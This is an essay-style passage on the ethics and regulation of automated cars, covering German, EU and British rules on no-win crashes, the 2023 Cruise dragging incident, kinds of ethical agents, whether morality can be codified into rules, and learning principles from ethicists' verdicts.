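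RSS has the strongest mathematical support. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof, made with a theorem-proving program, that RSS's rules for distance along the road prevent collisions. The team then converted the proven model into code and tested it in simulation. The proof applies to cars that behave as the model assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately, so a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can hit that person even while following the safe-distance rules.

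The Munich planner had run only in simulation when TUM (2023) announced plans to test it on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR. The planner's harm model is detailed, but its collision probabilities account only for uncertainty about where other road users will go, not for the chance that the car has miscounted or misidentified the people in front of it.

None of these tests made a car choose between people based on its own sensor data. Engineers could come closer to such a test without endangering anyone, for example by recording sensor data on a track with dummies and running each planner on the recordings. They could then measure how often an ordinary detection error changes who gets hit.

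## The rules that governments have written

Researchers and companies wrote the rule sets described above, and no manufacturer has to follow them. Governments have also written rules, and a car must meet some of them to be allowed on the road. An example helps show how the rules apply. A car with nobody inside cannot stop in time to avoid two pedestrians in its lane, but it could swerve onto the pavement, where one person is standing. In a variant, the car is sliding and will hit either the pair or the one person, so all three are already in danger. In another, it will hit either a child or an adult.

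### The German Ethics Commission

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to draw up guidelines for automated cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's 20 rules have no legal force, but German legislators later built on them.

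Under Rule 5, designers should keep dilemmas from arising, for example by making cars drive defensively, improving their brakes and restricting them to traffic they can handle. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The members had doubts even about this, because damage to property can hurt people later, such as when a tanker spills its oil or a city loses power. They adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

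Rule 8 deals with choices between one human life and another. The members concluded that these depend on the particular situation, so they cannot be "clearly standardized" or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. Part of their reasoning comes from German criminal law, which makes it unlawful for a driver to kill one person to save several others. A court that looks at the circumstances may still find the driver not culpable, but it judges one event afterwards, whereas a programmer has to write an instruction for events that have not happened yet.

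German lawyers have long discussed drivers in no-win situations. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) recounts a case that Josef Kohler published in 1915, in which a driver cannot stop and can only choose whom to hit. Kohler was certain that the law should not punish the driver. Kirchmair adds that excusing a person for a choice does not justify building a car to make the same choice.

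Rule 8 comes close to Lin's claim that some cases have no correct answer, but the programmer still has to decide what the car will do. A car that cannot stop will follow some path. If nobody has written an instruction for choosing between two lives and one, the planner will apply whatever instructions it has, such as a penalty for leaving the lane.

Rule 9 makes four statements about unavoidable accidents:

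- Any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, is forbidden.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

The ban on offsetting seems to conflict with the permission to reduce the number of injuries. In their explanation, the members rejected killing one person to save several others, so the car must not swerve onto the pavement. But when several people are already in danger, it seemed reasonable to them to require the path that kills the fewest people, which would send the sliding car towards the one pedestrian. They could not fully agree on this and asked for further study.

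The members also discussed a case much like Lin's bus on the cliff road, in which a car can avoid children playing on a hillside road only by driving over the edge. They objected that a programmer who settles this in advance takes away the occupant's own decision about whether to die. They refused to oblige anyone to die for others, but held that people involved in traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not. If the children count as uninvolved, either path breaks one of these principles.

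### What German law kept

In 2021, the German parliament turned part of this advice into law by adding section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. The official text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), requires cars with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
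3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weight them by personal characteristics.

Legislators left out the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people. As Kirchmair notes, the act neither forbids trading lives against each other nor requires a car to save the larger number. In the bill behind section 1e, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the German government (Bundesregierung) explained that it chose general wording because it thought rules for individual dilemmas would always have gaps and a general rule was a better framework for programmers. A company could therefore read "reduce harm" as a reason to swerve into the one pedestrian, and a court would have to decide whether the constitution allows that.

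The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's decree *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) adds that a car must not rank the protection of other road users or bystanders below that of its occupants. This rule responds to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's cars would put their occupants first. Legislators last amended the decree in May 2026.

The act also has a procedure for conflicts that leave time to think. If a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must stop as safely as possible and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. The government's examples include a traffic light stuck on red and a crashed vehicle that the car can pass only in the oncoming lane. Lin's example of a branch across the highway would also go to the supervisor. But the car must handle sudden problems by itself while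 moving, so the supervisor cannot help in a no-win case.

### The European regulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles throughout the EU. It is in force, and its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the amendment that led to this version, changed some definitions and added rules for automated valet parking, but did not change Annex II, which contains the performance requirements.

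Point 2.1.1.1 of that annex applies when there is "an unavoidable alternative risk to human life". The automated driving system then "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". Under the next point, the car must not prioritize protecting its occupants over protecting people outside it.

Under the regulation, designers may give everyone the same weight, or give people outside the car more, but they may not favour the passengers. In the earlier example of the car behind a cyclist, doubling the weight given to the passengers made the car squeeze past. The regulation would forbid that weighting in an emergency, but the ban may not apply here, because it is listed among the requirements for emergencies and overtaking a cyclist is ordinary driving.

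Annex II requires the car to give "the highest priority to the protection of human life" in ordinary driving. Applied strictly, this would keep cars at walking pace, because any extra speed adds some risk. The same list requires the car to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic. Designers therefore have to trade risk against delay, and the regulation does not set the rate. It defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. A car could meet that standard while making cyclists less safe, as long as it reduced the risk to other people by more.

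The valet parking rules of 2026 are simpler. A car that parks itself may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in or crossing its path. At 30 km/h, a car needs over four metres to stop even if it brakes hard at once. The manufacturer therefore has to choose a speed low enough for the car to stop in time for whatever might step out. Slowing down prevents the no-win case, and the delay matters little in a car park.

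It would be hard to prove after a crash that a car had broken the ban on weighting. The EU regulation requires cars to log the start of an emergency manoeuvre and any collision, along with the time, position, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. German law also requires the car's keeper to store data about near-accidents. But neither list includes the paths the planner rejected or the weights it used. An investigator would have to examine the software itself, which is especially hard with a learned network.

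### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles that aims for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) put a draft of the statement out for public consultation on 17 June 2026. The draft is not binding, but once the statement is final, the transport secretary must have particular regard to it when deciding whether a car can drive itself safely.

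A careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one. Officials define the standard by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. They decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions, partly because early deployments will be too small to show whether cars meet it. The Dutch vehicle authority has a more concrete definition for the lane-keeping systems it assesses, which is a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

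These definitions describe how a good driver avoids dangerous situations, but not what the driver should do when every available path would hit someone. Two careful and competent drivers might well choose differently in that case.

The draft's ten principles give a little more guidance, but the draft does not rank them. Under one, the car should minimise the potential for harm when a safety risk occurs, which favours hitting one pedestrian rather than two. Under another, it should behave predictably, which favours staying in the lane.

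Under the draft, cars should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This applies to everyday driving as well as emergencies, so it goes further than the EU's test of overall risk. The maker of Goodall's car, which edges away from trucks and towards small cars, would have to justify the added risk to people in small cars. Much would depend on what "disproportionate" means, which the draft does not define. The draft also partly answers whose driving a network should imitate, because it says that where developers use data from human drivers, those drivers should be unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

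The United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving in June 2026, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. UN regulations are for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global technical regulations are templates for national rules, including in countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. The UK government quoted a draft of the UN regulation as requiring at least the safety of "a competent and careful human driver", and expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027. Both texts include a duty to reduce the severity of collisions that the car cannot avoid, but this duty does not by itself settle whether one person's death is worse than serious injuries to two.

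China issued advisory ethics guidelines for developers of automated driving in July 2025. In the United States, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on moral dilemmas in 2023. Arizona's law, for example, required a car to reduce the risk of a crash if its driving system failed, such as by stopping safely, but did not mention dilemmas.

### One case under four texts

The table applies the German, European and British texts to the three versions of the case.

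| Text | Legal status | Two in the lane, one safe on the pavement | Two or one, all in danger | Child or adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Commission, rules 8 and 9 | Advice | Do not swerve | Probably hit the one, but members disagreed | Age may not count |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e | In force | Open | Open | Age may not count |
| EU regulation, Annex II | In force | Open | Open | Age may not count |
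| British draft principles | Draft of June 2026 | Open | Hit the one, if minimising harm means counting people | Open |

None of the texts determines whether the car hits the child or the adult. Where a text bans the use of age, a company can comply by having the car stay in its lane, choose at random or follow any other rule that ignores age. If the car stays in its lane and the child is there, it hits the child.

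The British draft does not ban the use of age, and it lists children, older adults and disabled people among those around whom a car should be especially considerate. The EU regulation also requires designers to take the vulnerability of road users into account. This is compatible with its ban on using personal characteristics if the two requirements apply at different times. A car may slow down near a school because children run into the road, but once it has to endanger one person or another, it may not choose between them by age.

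Even on this reading, neither the German act nor the EU regulation defines "personal characteristics" or "weighting" precisely enough to settle whether a car may take a person's fragility into account. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain impact would have a 10% chance of killing a 30-year-old pedestrian and a 30% chance of killing an 80-year-old. A planner that minimises expected deaths gives both lives the same weight, but if its injury model includes age, it will always hit the younger person if it must hit one of them.

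A planner that leaves age out of its estimates of harm, as the Munich planner does, would treat the two impacts as equally dangerous. If it then chose at random, the average risk of a death would be 20%, compared with 10% for a planner that used age.

### Why the law forbids ranking people

The Bundesregierung based the German ban on two articles of the constitution, which protect human dignity and the right to life and physical integrity. Its explanation is short, but the argument behind it runs roughly like this:

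1. Everyone has the same dignity, whatever their age, sex or state of health.
2. The state therefore may not treat one person's life as worth less than another's because of such features.
3. If the state approved cars that ranked people by these features, it would be authorising exactly that.
4. So it must make the absence of such a ranking a condition of approval.

The recitals of the EU regulation, where EU lawmakers usually explain their aims, give no reasons for its version of the ban.

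Dignity is also the basis of a 2006 judgment that shapes the German debate. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected a law that allowed hijacked aircraft to be shot down. It held that killing innocent passengers, even to save a larger number of people on the ground, would treat the passengers as mere instruments. The case was about sacrificing some people to save others, not about the passengers' personal characteristics. When legislators wrote section 1e, they left out the part of rule 9 that covers such sacrifices.

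### Whether a car may count lives

According to Kirchmair, most German legal scholars read the dignity clause as a strict ban on offsetting one life against another. Iris Eisenberger reached the same conclusion for Austria, arguing that nobody may write an algorithm to choose the path that kills the fewest people. If a court agreed, it could fill the gap in section 1e by forbidding the swerve onto the pavement.

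Several lawyers and ethicists, however, think the aircraft case is a poor guide to traffic. A member of the German commission explained in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that the passengers on the plane are real people whom the authorities can identify, whereas a programmer reduces casualties without knowing who the victims will be. The Ethics Commission compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand, because nobody knows who will be harmed. It added the condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user equally.

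That condition is hard to meet, because people who usually travel alone would bear more of the risk, like the few islanders at the south end in Taurek's example. If a car has to hit either one person or a pair, someone who is alone nine times out of ten has a 90% chance of being hit under a rule that spares the pair, but a 50% chance if the car chooses by coin toss. Nobody can exempt people who usually walk or cycle alone from this risk in the way doctors can exempt a patient who is known to react badly to a vaccine.

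Kirchmair relies instead on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to protect life. Kirchmair reads the article as neither forbidding nor requiring a car to spare the larger group, though the duty it imposes may favour doing so. Kirchmair cites the Moscow theatre siege case, in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of a dangerous gas against hostage-takers, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. As Kirchmair concedes, the gas was also meant to save the hostages. A pedestrian on the pavement gains nothing when a car swerves into them to spare a larger group, so the case gives little support for swerving.

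Kirchmair also argues that a state must justify whichever course it takes, and this argument is harder to answer. If the state forbids cars from choosing by the number of lives at stake, it lets more people die than necessary. If it requires them to, it shares responsibility for the deaths of the smaller group. If it makes no rule, car companies decide. German and EU legislators have made no rule, with little justification. An expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 also declined to prescribe an answer, and recommended involving the public.

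The case for counting lives is much stronger when everyone is already in danger. Hitting the one pedestrian does not use that person as a means of saving the other two, because the sliding car has to hit somebody. The main objection in the aircraft judgment therefore does not apply, although a follower of Taurek would still want to toss a coin. A legislator could permit counting here and forbid the swerve onto the pavement, as most members of the German commission seem to have been inclined to do.

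### Whether a ban on ranking is neutral

A ban on considering personal characteristics is an ethical position, even though it can look neutral. If a car has to hit either a child or an adult, ignoring age means giving no weight to the extra decades of life the child stands to lose. Many people think those decades should count, but the law doesn't allow it.

Defenders of the ban can accept that the two deaths are not equally sad and still hold that companies may not build a ranking of people into a product and that the state may not approve one. Similarly, criminal law does not let a murderer plead that the victim was old and had little time left. Defenders can also argue that a ranking would be hard to limit to age. If age matters because it predicts how many years a person has left, then chronic illness and some disabilities matter too, and the car would have the same reason to hit a sick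 person instead of a healthy one.

This is a good defence of the ban, but it does not help with the choice between one pedestrian and two. Taurek and Parfit agree that each person has equal worth but disagree about whether the number of people should matter.

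## Whether following rules amounts to a sense of ethics

A car could respect the ban on ranking people and still cause terrible harm in a situation its designers had not foreseen. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly registered a side collision, so the car followed its rule for such collisions and pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about six metres.

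The rule "after a collision, pull over" protects people nearly every time, because another vehicle may hit a car that stays in a live lane. But a driver who knew that someone was under the car would not pull over, even if no instructor had ever mentioned the exception. Whether a car that runs on rules could also recognize exceptions it was never given depends on how much that ability involves.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

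The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, arranges the possibilities from weakest to strongest:

- An *ethical impact agent* has good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or honesty built into its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount.
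- An *explicit ethical agent* can pick out what matters ethically in many kinds of situation and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. In Moor's terms, it acts "from" ethics and not merely "according to" it.
- A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will, and thoughts that are about things in the world. Normal adults are the main example.

Every car is an ethical impact agent, and a car with a pull-over rule is also an implicit ethical agent. Moor thinks engineers should aim for explicit ethical agents, because full ones may never exist and implicit ones are "too little".

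Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote the book *Moral Machines*, base their main distinction on what designers can foresee. As Wallach explains in *The Conscience Of The Machine*, a machine needs only *operational morality* if its designers can predict every situation it will meet. If they cannot, it needs *functional morality*, which means it considers a range of moral factors when choosing what to do. According to Yale Scientific, Wallach also places machines on two scales: autonomy, which is what a machine has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity, which is what information it can use in deciding. A hammer has neither, while the Cruise robotaxi had far more autonomy than sensitivity, because it had sole control of a heavy vehicle but failed to register the woman underneath it.

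A planner with a whole set of ethical rules is harder to classify. The Munich planner compares risks to several people and settles conflicts between principles, which sounds like functional morality. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, would still call it implicit. In their view, a machine that takes a table of numbers and picks the action with the highest score is no more an ethical reasoner than a calculator is. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference may sometimes be only one of degree, which seems to fit the Munich planner better. It can handle traffic scenes that nobody listed in advance, but it can respond only to the kinds of harm included in its formula. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that nothing below a full ethical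 agent is an agent at all. Accepting this would change the planner's classification without affecting how it drives the car.

### What an observer could test

A single good response reveals little about whether a car has a sense of ethics. If a car stays put when someone is trapped underneath, its designers may have written an exception for that case, or the car may have worked out the answer itself. To tell which, an observer has to test the car in situations its designers did not prepare for.

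| Kind of agent | Trapped person, designers foresaw it | Trapped person, designers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Stays put | Pulls over |
| Explicit | Stays put | Stays put |
| Full | Stays put, unless it chooses to do wrong | Stays put, unless it chooses to do wrong |

A tester could compare how the car behaves with a dummy under it, with a sandbag of the same weight under it, and with a dummy under it while a train approaches the level crossing where the car has stopped. An explicit ethical agent should behave differently in these cases, but should not respond to the colour of the dummy's coat. No such test could distinguish an explicit ethical agent from a well-behaved full ethical agent, because the difference between them is consciousness and free will.

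Moor would also ask the machine to justify its decisions. He prefers this to comparing its choices with people's, since people disagree. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues object that different ethical theories often recommend the same action, and that a machine could give respectable reasons that had nothing to do with why it acted. A tester can partly meet this objection by changing the fact the machine cites. If the car's explanation for staying put is that someone is underneath it, the tester can remove the dummy and repeat the test. If the car still doesn't move, the explanation was false or incomplete.

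Dyrkolbotn and colleagues propose two conditions for explicit agency. The first is that some theory of which actions are ethical predicts the machine's behaviour better than any other known theory. The second is that nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose an ethical action. If a company could prove that its car would never drag anyone, the car would count as an implicit agent in that respect. These conditions may help lawyers decide when a failure is a product defect, but they are a strange account of moral ability, because people who are reliably decent still have a sense of ethics.

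### The argument that morality does not fit into rules

The claim that people can state what morality requires in a finite set of usable rules is called codifiability. Philosophers who reject it can argue against rule-following cars as follows:

1. No finite set of usable rules captures what morality requires.
2. A car that runs on rules does only what its rules dictate.
3. So whatever its rules are, the car will sometimes do wrong in a situation they do not fit.
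4. On the road, some of these wrongs will be disasters.

John McDowell defended the first premise in 1979. He argued that however carefully someone turns a good person's outlook into a code, applying the code mechanically will seem wrong in some cases, even to its author. One explanation is Jonathan Dancy's *particularism*, the view that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. If you lend me a book, that is normally a reason for me to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library. Similarly, if a car is blocking a lane, that is normally a reason to move it, but after a crash, firefighters may want it left there as a barrier between them and the traffic.

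Dancy applied this view to machines in a published exchange about Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011). He wrote that negligence, for example, has no general criteria, yet people who understand the concept can recognise it case by case, and that this is why American law leaves the matter to juries. He concluded that engineers should try to build machines that respond appropriately to subtly different situations, rather than machines that follow moral principles. He suggested that such machines might learn from cases, as children do.

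The Cruise crash is less clear evidence for McDowell and Dancy than it looks, because the software had its facts wrong. A human driver who believed a car had hit them from the side might have pulled over too. But a driver who had just seen a woman disappear in front of the bonnet would get out and look for her before moving. People know what to look for partly because they know what matters, so failing to notice something can be a moral failing as well as a factual error.

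### Patching the rule

The obvious remedy is to add an exception, so that the car pulls over unless someone may be under it. The following figures are invented. Out of 100,000 collisions, 100 leave a person trapped, and pulling over seriously injures every one of them. Stopping in the lane leads, in one of every 500 cases, to a second crash that seriously injures one person. A sensor check detects 99% of trapped people but gives a false alarm in 5% of the other collisions.

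| Rule | Injured by dragging | Injured in second crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull over | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always stay put | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Pull over unless the check finds someone | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The exception prevents 89 of the 100 injuries. It also injures about ten people who would have been unharmed under the original rule, nearly all of them after a false alarm. When the alarm goes off, there is only about a 2% chance that anyone is under the car. The designers can make the check less sensitive, which would reduce second crashes but leave more people being dragged, so they are again choosing how to weigh one person's risk against another's.

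The exception then needs its own exceptions, because the car may have stopped on a level crossing with a train coming, or its battery may be on fire. If the designers add "unless staying put would kill the person underneath", they have to decide how far the car may drag someone to get them off the rails. Ten such yes-or-no circumstances can combine in 1,024 ways, and 20 can combine in more than a million. Most combinations need no special treatment, which is why lists of exceptions work as well as they do, but engineers cannot test every combination to find the few that need it.

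None of this proves the first premise, because a complete list of exceptions might exist even though nobody has written one. But engineers cannot use a set of rules that is too long to write and test.

### Replies on behalf of rules

W. D. Ross would say that the pull-over rule doesn't need exceptions. In 1930, he listed several *prima facie duties*, such as keeping promises, repairing wrongs and not harming people. Each duty always counts, but another may outweigh it, as when someone breaks a small promise to help a person in need. In the Cruise case, the duty not to endanger the traffic behind conflicts with the duty not to injure the woman further, and the second is plainly stronger.

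Ross's view also answers the example of the firefighters. Danger to people always matters, and blocking a lane usually increases that danger but in this case reduces it, so the underlying reason is the same. This seems to me the best answer to particularism, but it gives a programmer only half of what the car needs, because Ross offered no formula for weighing the duties against each other. He thought that people have to study the situation and form the best opinion they can, whereas a programmer has to set the weights in a cost function beforehand.

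Allen takes a position between Ross and Dancy. He treats principles as rules of thumb that point to features that mattered in other cases and may matter in this one, and he doubts that any higher principle can settle every conflict between them. He also suggests that ethical theories may be useful mainly for judging actions afterwards rather than guiding them at the time. Companies already do something like this when they investigate a crash and then change the software, as Cruise did, but this approach requires somebody to be hurt first.

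Brad Hooker's *rule-consequentialism* judges whole codes of rules by their results. Roughly, an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would have the best expected consequences if nearly everyone accepted it. Teaching a code takes time and effort, so the best code for people is fairly short and simple. It includes a rule to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking other rules. A rule such as "Pull over, unless that would be disastrous" would not solve the whole problem, because the car's planner would still have to recognise when pulling over would be disastrous. Hooker accepts that applying rules takes imagination and judgement.

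His theory is more helpful for choosing between codes. By its standard, the patched rule in the table is better than either simple rule, even though a car following it still drags one person. A company can write a code once and copy it to every car, so a fleet can also use a much longer code than people could learn, up to the length its engineers can check.

Another reply is that driving is a narrow activity. A car can do little more than steer, brake, accelerate and signal, and its operator can keep it off certain streets or out of bad weather. Moor assumes for the sake of argument that no algorithm gives the right answer in every situation, and points out that people manage without one. A robot likewise needs only to be competent, and it may do well enough in a limited range of situations. He regards computers' lack of common sense as probably the most serious objection, because they do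 badly in open, unpredictable surroundings. City streets are unpredictable in this way, even though a car has few possible actions.

A narrow activity usually has a safe fallback for surprises, and for self-driving cars that was meant to be pulling over. A better fallback would be for the car to stop after any collision with a person and ask a human before moving again. This would probably have prevented the car in San Francisco from dragging the woman. Because this fallback relies on a person's sense of ethics, it works only if the car can safely wait and a person is free to answer. Those conditions did not always hold for Waymo's cars during the 2025 blackout.

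The argument that ethics cannot be codified is therefore a strong reason to think that any practical set of rules will fail in some situations. A rule-following car would not necessarily do more harm than human drivers, who also fail, often for worse reasons. But it could not detect that a good rule had stopped making sense unless its designers had anticipated how that might happen.

### When experts would have a car break the law

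Most drivers recognise exceptions to traffic laws without needing a list. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. They showed each expert a video of an automated car behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. A double yellow line forbids crossing into the other lane, which is empty for the moment, and no safe place to pass is in sight. The passenger has an important meeting to get to.

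The interviewers asked what would happen next and why, and some experts also volunteered what the car *should* do. Only one, a specialist in the law of automated vehicles, thought that it should stay behind the cyclist and that engineers should keep programming cars to obey the rules. Several others thought it should cross the line and overtake. They argued that a car crawling behind a bicycle disrupts traffic, makes the cyclist nervous, frustrates the people behind and may lead to new risks. Many of those who predicted overtaking expected a human driver to take over, which a robotaxi passenger cannot do.

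Nearly all the experts put safety first, but they disagreed about what it required. One thought the car would stay behind because overtaking is risky, while another thought it should overtake because staying behind disrupts the traffic. On Ross's account, both experts count danger as a reason against an action, but they disagree about which action is more dangerous. This is simpler than the explanation a particularist might give, that one reason supports opposite actions. The expert who wanted the car to overtake did not think cars should always copy human drivers, and said they should obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore it.

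Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews: safety always comes first, obeying the law is the default, and the car may depart from the law for values such as comfort or efficiency, provided that safety is "fully maintained". Read strictly, that condition would rule out overtaking in their own example, because no safe passing place is visible. One expert pointed out that a car that accepted no risk would never move. The guidelines therefore need a threshold for acceptable risk, which the interviews do not provide.

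The interviews are modest evidence, partly because the scenario involves a delay rather than a crash. The interviewers deliberately avoided asking what the car ought to do, so the experts who offered an opinion may not be typical of the 18. The paper also reports one expert's view inconsistently, listing the same person both among those who would have the car overtake and as someone who favours strict rule-following on principle.

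Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think people are entitled to expect a car to break a traffic rule when doing so would greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident. They also think this behaviour is hard to achieve without some explicit ethical agency. But Gerdes and Thornton's simulated car crossed the centre line to pass an obstacle only because its designers had set a low penalty for doing so. Breaking a rule for a good purpose therefore does not by itself show that a car understood the purpose.

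### The argument from the right reasons

Suppose that engineers solved all these problems and built a car that always did the right thing. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, would still see something wrong with letting it decide who lives and who dies. Their subject is autonomous weapons, against which they raise two objections. One is a version of the argument about codifiability, and the other runs roughly like this:

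1. To act for a reason, an agent must have something like beliefs and desires, or must be able to treat a fact as counting in favour of an action.
2. Machines cannot do this.
3. So a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even when it does the right thing.
4. There is a serious moral objection to giving life-and-death decisions to something that cannot act for the right reasons.

Two cases about soldiers support the fourth premise. One soldier hates an ethnic group and enlists to kill its members, but he fights in a just war and kills only legitimate targets. The other is a sociopath who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to fight, even though neither does anything a good soldier would not. A machine resembles the sociopath. If the patched car stays put after a collision, it does so because a sensor value has crossed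 a threshold, not because the woman is in pain.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disputes that the second premise holds for all possible machines. A person can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker pen to write on a whiteboard, without feeling anything in particular. If beliefs and desires do not have to be felt, something without consciousness could have them and act for moral reasons. But Semler also requires a moral agent to use moral concepts flexibly, in new combinations, and to tell moral rules from mere conventions. A planner that stores harm as a number for each predicted impact falls far short of this standard. Semler's argument therefore allows that a future car could act for moral reasons, but gives no reason to think that today's cars do.

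Moor makes a related point by comparing ethics to chess. A chess program plays well without being conscious because it gets the right information and processes it well, and he thinks the same could hold for ethics. The comparison holds only if motives are as irrelevant to ethics as they are to whether a chess move wins, but Purves and colleagues think motives matter to the morality of killing.

The fourth premise is easier to dispute when applied to cars. A car does not act for bad reasons, as the hateful soldier does, because it has no reasons at all. The sociopath is a closer match, but part of the unease about him may be a fear of what he will do when nobody is watching, and engineers can at least test a car for that. No one objects that an airbag saves people without caring about them. Purves and colleagues can reply that an airbag does not select its victims, and they limit their objection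 to life-and-death decisions. They also accept that the objection can be outweighed, for instance if machines made far fewer mistakes than people. That concession matters a great deal for cars, whose main promised benefit is fewer crashes, and it leaves the objection applying chiefly to no-win cases, which are rare.

Another reply is that it is enough for the car's designers to have the reasons behind its behaviour. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued in 2017 that cars have no moral agency and little need to be taught ethics, because people can make most of the necessary choices for them. An engineer adds a check for trapped people because dragging someone is horrific. When the car later stays put, it carries out a decision that a person made for the right reason, much as a nurse may follow a protocol that a doctor wrote with patients' welfare in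 mind.

This reply works well for situations the designers considered, but it is weaker for others. Nobody at Cruise had decided that a car should move with a woman underneath it. The designers wrote the pull-over rule to protect people, which in that situation was a reason not to pull over. The nurse could have noticed this and set the protocol aside.

If the reasons behind a car's decisions are its designers', the designers are also responsible for those decisions. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue that existing product-liability law can deal with implicit ethical agents, since their failures are defects, but that it fits explicit agents poorly, because an explicit agent can make a bad decision without being defective. A company might therefore gain in court by describing its car as a moral reasoner that made an unfortunate choice. Courts should ask for evidence from tests like those with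 the dummy and the sandbag before accepting that description.

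## Whether a car can learn ethics from people

Dancy suggested that machines might learn ethics from cases, as children do. If that worked, nobody would have to write down the exceptions to a rule such as "pull over after a collision", because the car would pick them up from people who recognise them. The argument for learned ethics, meaning a decision policy fitted to human judgements or behaviour, runs as follows:

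1. People often know what is right in a particular case without being able to state a rule that covers it.
2. Their judgements and their driving reflect this knowledge.
3. A large enough record of those judgements, or of that driving, therefore contains the knowledge.
4. A model fitted to the record will make similar choices in new cases.
5. So a car can acquire moral knowledge that nobody has written down.

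Elluswamy's puddle example supports the first premise, since a driver can immediately decide whether to drive around a puddle but could hardly put numbers on that decision. The other premises depend on whom the designers ask, what they ask, and how the model uses the answers.

### Principles from ethicists' verdicts

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that works out general principles from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. One of its subjects is a car that can take control from a human driver. An ethicist enters a case, scores the two possible actions on duties such as staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, and says which action is better.

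Suppose a driver keeps weaving out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and +1. The ethicist thinks the car should take control. The program subtracts the second set of scores from the first and records that a gain of 2 on lane-keeping justified a loss of 2 on autonomy.

The program starts with a principle so loose that it ranks every action above every other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle no longer supports any action the ethicist rejected. If this also rules out an action the ethicist approved, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to name a missing duty or use a finer scale. This process gets people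 to state some of the knowledge they could not state at the start.

The program derived a five-clause principle from six driving cases. Under this principle, one action is better than another if, for example, it does better at staying in lane or at preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car would steer back and hit the child if it took control. Taking control does better at staying in lane, and leaving the driver alone does better at preventing harm, so the principle ranks each action above the other. If someone entered this case, the program would add a condition to the clause about lanes, but someone would have to think of the case first, just as someone has to think of the exceptions to a written rule.

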